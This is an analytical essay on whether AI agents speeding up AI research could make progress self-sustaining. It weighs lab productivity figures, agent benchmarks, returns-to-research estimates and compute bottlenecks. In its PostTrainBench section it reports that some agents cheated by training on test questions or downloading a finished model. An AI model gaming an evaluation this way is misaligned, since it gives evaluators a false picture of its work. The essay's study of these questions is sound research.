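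Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5. Anthropic derived these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. Outsiders therefore can't check how the models distinguished "collaborates" from "leads", and a small change in that distinction could reclassify a lot of the work.

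Even if accurate, the 26 per cent figure is not a direct measure of how much faster the work went. If that 26 per cent of the work had needed no human time, and everything else had taken as long as before, the staff could have done about 1.35 times as much. Any larger gain would have to come from the work on which Claude and people collaborate, and the index doesn't measure how much time collaboration saves.

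Three months after Anthropic's June report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a similar change. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

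That ratio measures running time, so an hour that an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour in which it fixes an important bug. It doesn't mean that the agents did three-quarters of the research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise notes that the figure measures work delegated, not researchers replaced.

In July, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. If it rose from 0.05 per cent to 5 per cent, 95 per cent of the compute was still going elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues themselves assume that spending on inference remains small compared with spending on staff and experiments. The increase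 shows that researchers found the agents worth much more compute than before, but it doesn't measure research output.

OpenAI also reports that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks whose outcome was clear. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge these sessions and left out those whose outcome was uncertain, which could favour tasks with an obvious right answer. The technologist Ramez Naam, however, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat. Such trends are hard to interpret because researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, so a flat success rate may conceal an improvement.

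The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Better agents may be part of the reason, but OpenAI notes that its compute has also grown significantly. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, with about half of the 2025 total going to research and training. A researcher with several times as many chips would run more experiments even without an agent.

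At OpenAI, attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that people have moved to. These declines suggest that agents have removed a real source of delay. Although less formal than some of OpenAI's other indicators, they may be among the more reliable because they don't depend on people estimating their own productivity.

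### What agents achieve on research problems

Agents do best when they can measure their own success. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the training code for a small AI model while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about 3-fold on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

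Anthropic warns against reading the result as a 52-fold speed-up of a real training run, because the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers at a frontier company have already removed most of the obvious waste from their code. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, and so can become at most twice as fast. The test is good evidence that models have improved at this kind of work and now surpass people at it, but poor evidence of how much of the work remains.

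Some gains reach real systems. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously implemented several of the improvements that made the company's models cheaper to run.

Agents have also carried out a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. AI safety researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment Anthropic describes, the floor was the weak model's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The aim was to get the strong model as close to the ceiling as possible with only the weak model supervising it. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap.

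Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while agents running on Claude recovered 97 per cent. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. Two people working normal weeks would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as much working time. The result shows that a company can buy ten times the hours for less than many researchers earn in a month, provided that the problem has a score the agents can work towards. It doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour.

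The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were scored on how well their methods worked on the models in the experiment, so they had an incentive to find whatever worked on those. A recovery of 97 per cent may therefore be of little use to the company, though people's methods often fail at larger scale too.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tested agents on a job closer to everyday AI development. Each agent had ten hours on a single H100 chip to improve a small pretrained model's score on a given benchmark. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent, while the developers' own released versions averaged 51.1 per cent, though the developers had far more time and computing power. On one benchmark, which measures how well models call software tools, an agent's version of a model scored 89 per cent and the official version scored 67 per cent. Some agents cheated,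 for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one. The tests date from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

Agents still do much worse at debugging complicated systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the companies' own reports show that recent models generally outperform people who have had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. An agent can see whether it is getting closer after each attempt at an optimization problem, but it may get no such sign on a debugging problem until it finds the fault.

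Open-ended research is harder still, because someone has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished studies for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. The test covered only two studies, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them strict. Even so, the agents failed the most direct independent test of whether they can replace a researcher.

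### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose promising problems, recognise dead ends and know which results to trust. Anthropic thinks people still have better taste than AI systems, and tried to measure the gap. It picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a detour. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

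Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues write that Mythos Preview beat people 64 per cent of the time, but they don't mention that Anthropic had picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

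The selection of moments strongly affects the result. By a rough calculation, a model that wins 64 per cent of comparisons when the researcher has gone wrong and 20 per cent when the researcher has chosen well would win more than half overall only if researchers went wrong in over two-thirds of all decisions. They surely don't go wrong that often. As Anthropic says, the 129 moments are more useful for comparing one model with the next, and by that measure, models improved considerably in five months. They could already be useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but the researcher would first have to notice the problem.

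OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Agents may influence plans more than this share suggests, since it may take only a paragraph to recommend an experiment that occupies thousands of chips. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, even though it considers that it now has an automated "research intern".

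Studies of AI-generated ideas show why research taste is hard to test. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), Si and colleagues had more than 100 researchers who work on language models write and review ideas, and the reviewers rated the AI-generated ideas as more novel than the human ones. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. The scores of the AI ideas then fell much further than those of the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas ended up ahead. Reviewers who see only a proposal may therefore reward ideas that sound good. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, but workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them.

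Anthropic doubts that models' lack of research taste will hold progress back for long. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If models can do nearly all of that, each person can direct far more work even if the models never develop good taste. The argument is plausible about labour. But a company with the labour to carry out ten times as many ideas, without ten times the chips, has to turn most of them down, so choosing between them matters more. Anthropic reports that it already has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

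### From output per person to the pace of progress

To estimate how a fourfold uplift would affect the pace of AI progress, if it were real, Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics. If a company divides its money sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which its research effort grows when it gets 1 per cent more of that input. They cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model went on researchers' salaries. With that share, and with compute held constant, research effort grows with the cube root of output per person, so a fourfold uplift would raise it by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.59.

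Progress also comes from training compute, which has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3- to 10-fold a year. These factors multiply, so each one's contribution is proportional to its logarithm. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms account for about 42 per cent of total progress if they improve 3-fold a year and about 60 per cent if they improve 10-fold. The table assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to research effort while training compute grows as before.

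| Output per person | Research effort | Overall progress, if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Overall progress, if algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | +12% | +5% | +7% |
| 2 times | +26% | +11% | +16% |
| 4 times | +59% | +25% | +36% |

The range reported in METR's survey would thus make progress about 5 to 16 per cent faster, and the median answer at Anthropic would make it 25 to 36 per cent faster. These figures may be too high, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work and a one-off increase in effort yields less as the easier discoveries run out. They could be too low if AI systems also get more out of each experiment, or if staff now account for more than a third of the spending. The cube root is least reliable for large changes such as a fourfold uplift, since it assumes that extra labour can keep making up for a lack of compute at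 the same rate.

Measured progress has sped up by more than the table suggests. Anthropic notes that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. But AI's help with research can't have caused most of that speedup. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its capabilities index to early 2024. That was a year before Claude Code came out, when Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code. Reinforcement learning and larger budgets are more likely causes. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. If AI's contribution becomes large, progress should speed up beyond the trend that began in 2024.

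## When the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself

A single gain in research productivity, however large, keeps progress accelerating only if the better models it produces speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining discoveries.

Forethought illustrates this race with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce doubles each time. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. The dividing line is exactly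 twice as many papers for each doubling, which keeps the pace constant because the workforce has doubled too.

### From elasticities to a test

Economists apply this reasoning to real companies using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If 1 per cent more researchers make 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. Elasticities along a chain multiply, so if 1 per cent more discoveries raised sales by 2 per cent, 1 per cent more researchers would raise sales by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues use this property to measure a feedback loop one link at a time.

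They start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the number of researchers, the improvement in a year is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β). The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to *L*^λ / *A*^β. Ord (2026) explains the two exponents in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work or struggle to coordinate, which economists call stepping on toes. β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which economists call fishing out. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate.

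To keep growth steady, research effort therefore has to keep growing. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort or *r*, measures how much growth in efficiency a company gets for a given growth in effort. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, *r* is 2, so effort that grows by 10 per cent a year sustains efficiency growth of 20 per cent a year. In Forethought's toy model, *r* is about 0.6 in the case where progress slows down and about 1.7 in the case where it speeds up.

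In Jones's model, people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues add AI systems. Higher algorithmic efficiency produces more capable models from the same training compute, more capable models add to research effort, and the additional effort raises efficiency further. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

*returns to research effort × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.*

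If the product is below 1, growth slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips, as they do now. AI may still speed up progress considerably. At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate even if companies add no more people or chips. Above 1, that growth rate rises as efficiency rises.

Much of the literature discusses only *r*, because it is about the period after full automation. If AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers, the other two terms multiply to 1 and the condition becomes *r* > 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

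Passing the threshold doesn't have to make progress infinite, even in a mathematical model. In the accelerating version of the toy model, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ord shows that this result depends on the formula. In one of his examples, each doubling raises the growth rate by the same amount, so successive doublings might take roughly 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Growth is always faster than exponential, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, so capability doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Ord thinks such formulas describe progress only for a limited period, after which something the model leaves out takes over.

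The test also holds chips and data constant. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens when revenue from better models pays for more of both. The acceleration then sustains itself if the strengths of several feedback channels add up to more than 1, so channels that are each too weak alone could sustain it together. However, the channels that run through the economy are slower, and Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their numerical estimate.

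### What the available numbers imply

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and research effort seems to have grown about as fast. Each year, leading companies have increased their staff two- to threefold, and the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold.

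The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency is based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. Each doubling adds about 4.5 points, or about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency.

With these values, the product reaches 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, since 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15. A 15 per cent increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by 15 per cent, because *r* is 1. That raises capability by 0.15 × 6.5, or about one point, which raises effort by another 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

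Nobody has measured how much research effort rises with each point, so Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The older model scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff now produce four times as much, as they estimated in the company's survey, the average gain is about 9 per cent a point and the product is 0.56. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would mean about 4 per cent a point and a product of 0.28. The feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration in either case.

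Even the lower figure may be too high, because it treats output per person as research effort. If staff make up a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in output per person raises research effort by only 59 per cent. That is about 3 per cent per point over 16 points, which lowers the product to 0.19.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points may understate what the newest models add. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If output per person doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17 per cent per point in output per person, or about 6 per cent per point in research effort. The average also combines figures for different models, since the survey was about Mythos Preview and the 16-point gap is between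 Sonnet and Opus.

Chan and colleagues cite this calibration when they write that the gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold. The response seems to be rising, but the published figures don't show how close it is to the threshold. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and describe the link from capability to algorithmic progress as its most uncertain part. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

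The paper also suggests estimating that link from spending. Older data from Epoch AI imply that one more ECI point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying that figure by the share of the research budget spent on running them gives the increase in research effort per ECI point. To reach 15 per cent with *r* at 1, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on AI researchers. Companies don't publish this share, but it is probably still low, so by this estimate, too, the condition is out of reach until AI systems do much more of the research.

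### How researchers estimate the returns

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the historical growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. This works as long as both have grown fairly steadily. Forethought gives a rough example for algorithms of all kinds. The typical family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an *r* of 4. Forethought puts little trust in this figure, because a count of all programmers is a poor measure of how many people were working on those algorithms.

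In March 2025, Forethought relied on more careful statistical estimates by Epoch AI for AI and related fields. The most relevant was for image recognition, where the central estimate of *r* was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

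These estimates cover only efficiency. Forethought argued that improvements after training might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that entirely new capabilities might raise it by a similar factor. Its best guess for *r* was 1 to 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. Both upward adjustments are judgements about things nobody had measured, and without them the evidence would put *r* much closer to the threshold.

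Chan and colleagues rely on later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 estimated *r* for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1 for image recognition, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. After full automation, progress would accelerate strongly if *r* were 1.9 but gradually slow down if it were 0.7.

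The data have weaknesses that wider ranges would not fix. Ho and Whitfill used publication records in each field as a stand-in for research effort, but ideas cross between fields. For example, today's language models use residual connections, which pass information around a layer of the network. These came from research on image recognition, so a count of language researchers leaves out their inventors. If the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the one under study, total effort grew more slowly than the count did, and the true *r* is higher than estimated. If they grew faster, it is lower.

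A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress credited to researchers in these estimates may have come from larger experiments, or from algorithms that help only in large training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that the estimates are therefore too high for periods when the chip supply grows slowly or not at all.

Averaged over the three fields, the estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. The usual reasoning is that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number should less than double the rate. The data may be too thin to estimate the two exponents separately. Their ratio could still be roughly right, but the implausible λ makes it hard to be confident in it.

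It is also unclear how the efficiency estimates translate into the size of an AI workforce. The estimates for AI measure how much compute or data it takes to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends directly on how much compute each one needs to run. Better training mostly produces smarter researchers, and Chan and colleagues call it a "potentially questionable" assumption that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. The assumption could overstate or understate the benefit of better training. Many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case smarter AI systems would add more than the assumption allows. Ord makes a related point about models in which better software only produces more AI researchers of the same ability. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something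 of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Economists developed these models for technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, the models imply that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress instantly, but some problems can't be solved until others have been. The models are therefore least reliable when research effort increases suddenly and enormously, as it might with full automation.

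### How much depends on the returns

The conclusion that the feedback is too weak is sensitive to *r*, so the table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*. Only the 15 per cent figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The other figures are new calculations using their formula and their value of 6.5.

| Basis for the returns | Returns (*r*) | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
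|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| Efficiency grows 3-fold a year (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| Lowest central estimate by Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 | 13% |
| Highest central estimate by Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 8% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year (all software, Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the gain is 9 per cent a point, the conclusion changes once *r* exceeds about 1.8, as in the last two rows. With a gain of 4 per cent, *r* would have to exceed about 3.6.

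But the 9 per cent and the higher values of *r* don't fit together well, because they are based on different inputs. Ho and Whitfill compare progress with the number of researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues compare it with all research effort, including experiment compute. There are two consistent ways to do the calculation. The first counts only people, and pairs the 9 per cent gain in their output with an *r* of 1.2 to 1.9, which gives a product between 0.68 and 1.07. This version assumes that experiment compute keeps growing alongside the number of researchers, as it did in the past, so even a product above 1 would not show that AI could sustain the acceleration by itself.

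The other method counts all inputs throughout. The gain is then about 3 per cent per point, and the product is 0.19 if efficiency triples each year and about 0.4 if it grows tenfold. This method fits the definition of self-sustaining acceleration more closely, and it puts the feedback well below the threshold even with the highest *r* in the table. The conclusion that the feedback cannot yet sustain itself is therefore stronger than the table suggests, at least for the average effect of AI since early 2025. A steep rise in what each new model adds could still overturn it.

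### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known evidence for steep diminishing returns. It compares research effort with results in several industries and finds that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more researchers than before to keep up the same rate of progress. If AI research follows the same pattern, each new generation of models will face harder problems than the last.

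This evidence against self-sustaining acceleration is weaker than it appears, because ideas can get much harder to find while *r* remains far above 1, as they have in computer hardware. Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative research spending has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five. These may be overestimates, and they count everything that research money buys, including equipment. But they show that an industry can need ever more researchers and still get more than one doubling of performance for each doubling of effort. For the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than output per person, which suggests an *r* below 1. Ideas have become harder to find in both cases, so that trend alone doesn't show which one AI resembles, and the prospects for self-sustaining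 acceleration depend on the answer.

Forethought also argues that AI software probably has a lot of room left to improve. By common estimates, the first systems able to automate AI research will most likely need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which means that much more efficient learning must be possible. There is also no obvious reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. This is a good argument that progress won't stop soon, but it is weak evidence about *r*, because a doubling of efficiency may be physically possible and still take ten times as much work as the last one.

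A newer argument comes from watching AI agents work on algorithms. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. A robot that can reach two metres quickly strips the lower branches, and adding a second robot of the same height only strips them sooner. People with ladders still have to pick the rest, and the next big gain comes from a taller robot.

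The forum version of *An apple picking model for AI R&D* concludes that one agent can be as good as one person even though two agents are not as good as two people. Agents can improve an algorithm a lot if only people have worked on it before, but much less if other agents have already improved it. On what the post calls a very loose reading of the evidence, agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about as much as a month of professional work. They then got stuck until a stronger model or better supporting software came along. Each generation of models would therefore bring a one-time jump.

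METR found a similar pattern when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The programmers' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run on one heavily optimized program, so other problems may show a different pattern.

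If this pattern is general, a company can't start an intelligence explosion just by running more copies of its current model. Better models might still start one, since a taller robot can reach apples that no number of shorter ones could. That depends on whether each generation is enough of an improvement to bring the next one sooner, and the one after that sooner still. We can't tell from the orchard comparison without knowing how much taller each robot will be and how many apples grow higher up.

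Feedback that passes the test may do so only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45 per cent, and cutting it to a hundredth reduces the total by 49.5 per cent. Overall efficiency can't more than double unless the other process improves too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs.

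An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms, and these might improve faster while progress on other economically useful work continued at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. Scores on benchmarks of AI research would then rise steeply well before much changed in the rest of the economy. But a narrow system might also discover a better way of learning that helped with everything else.

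### What companies could publish

AI companies have, or could collect, most of the missing numbers. To estimate *r* more precisely, Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, for which outsiders have only uncertain estimates. They also want companies to report how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and inference, and how each part has changed over time. A total headcount is not enough because it includes employees who aren't researchers or engineers. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales would help with a different term of the condition by testing the assumption that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute.

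The most valuable thing to measure would be how much research effort responds to AI capability. A company could randomly assign its researchers to a more or a less capable model and compare what the two groups achieve. The models would have to be several ECI points apart, because small differences are hard to detect, as METR's late-2025 trial showed. Companies could also report what share of their technical advances came from AI, and how much people, agents and mixed teams achieve on real training problems with the same budget.

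To find out how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips, a company could randomly vary how much staff and experiment compute each team gets. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The managers' guesses would be weak evidence, but people outside the company lack even that.

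Companies have reasons to keep some of these figures from competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to send standard reports, which need not be public, to regulators and independent auditors. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. A regulator with the spending shares and the results of even one good trial could repeat the calculation for each new model and see whether the product was approaching 1.

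## Whether computing power for experiments would limit the speed-up

The condition *r* > 1 for progress after full automation leaves out experiments. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, for example, research effort is the efficiency of the AI systems multiplied by the stock of chips that run them. But AI researchers also need chips to test whether a new training method works. If a company gets a hundred times as many AI researchers and no more chips for experiments, each of them can test only a hundredth as much. They may choose their tests better and waste fewer runs, but at some point adding researchers only makes the wait for chips longer. And because ideas get harder to find, each advance would take more experiments than the last.

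### How much compute goes to experiments

Experiments already use most of AI companies' research compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and $1.8 billion on inference, mostly for customers. Only about $500 million of the research spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These totals are based on investor documents from before the end of the year and a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time.

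Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public. Final training runs took 12.3 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, which spent more than twenty times as much as either. Companies behind the frontier might be expected to experiment less because they can copy what has worked elsewhere, but only MiniMax's figure fits that expectation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

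A company can't run many more experiments by taking chips from its other work. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers and training new models in 2024, it would have had only about 1.5 times as much compute for everything else. AI researchers also run on chips, so running more of them leaves fewer chips for experiments. A large increase in the number of experiments would have to come from new chips or from experiments that use less compute.

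### How well labour can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more chips per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. If σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs one driver per bus. The standard formula assumes that σ is the same at every ratio:

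*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*F* is research effort, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is the labour of people and AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ = 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case.

With equal weights and compute held at 1, raising labour from 1 to 100 increases research effort to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98, if σ is 0.5. More labour only shrinks the second term in the denominator towards zero, so research effort can never exceed 2 at this σ. If σ is 1, the same increase in labour raises research effort to the square root of 100, which is 10. If σ is 2, research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

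| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | none |

The weights also matter. If labour has a weight of one-third, in line with its share of costs in the earlier calculations, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 4.6-fold at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can rise at most 1.5-fold, however much labour increases.

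An elasticity below 1 doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion in which years of progress are compressed into months. If the limit is 30-fold and the pace of discovery is proportional to research effort, a year of software progress would at first take about 12 days. If the limit is twofold, it would take six months. So it matters a lot how far below 1 the elasticity is.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked when growth in algorithmic efficiency would become explosive in the stricter sense, after full automation and with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the condition is *r* > 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and growth can be explosive only if each discovery makes the next one easier. They find this implausible,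 because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from four companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, so they could look at how much more compute per employee the companies used in response.

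When they measured compute by its total amount, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. They then tried a version in which the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model matters instead. A company whose training runs grow tenfold needs ten times the compute to run the same number of these experiments. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows with them.

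An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant while the price of compute halves, and a company triples its compute per researcher. It now spends 1.5 times as much on compute per researcher, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6. But if its training runs also grew tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much as before, and the company can run only 0.3 times as many per researcher. The number of experiments has fallen by a smaller factor than their price has risen, so the implied elasticity is about 0.75.

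The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so changed the answer completely. However, the first version has better data.

Neither dataset is good. Headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The roughest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown for the same company and year suggests everything except the final training runs cost about nine times as much as those runs. An error by the same factor every year would not affect σ, because the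 method uses only proportional changes, but the true ratio may well have changed over ten years.

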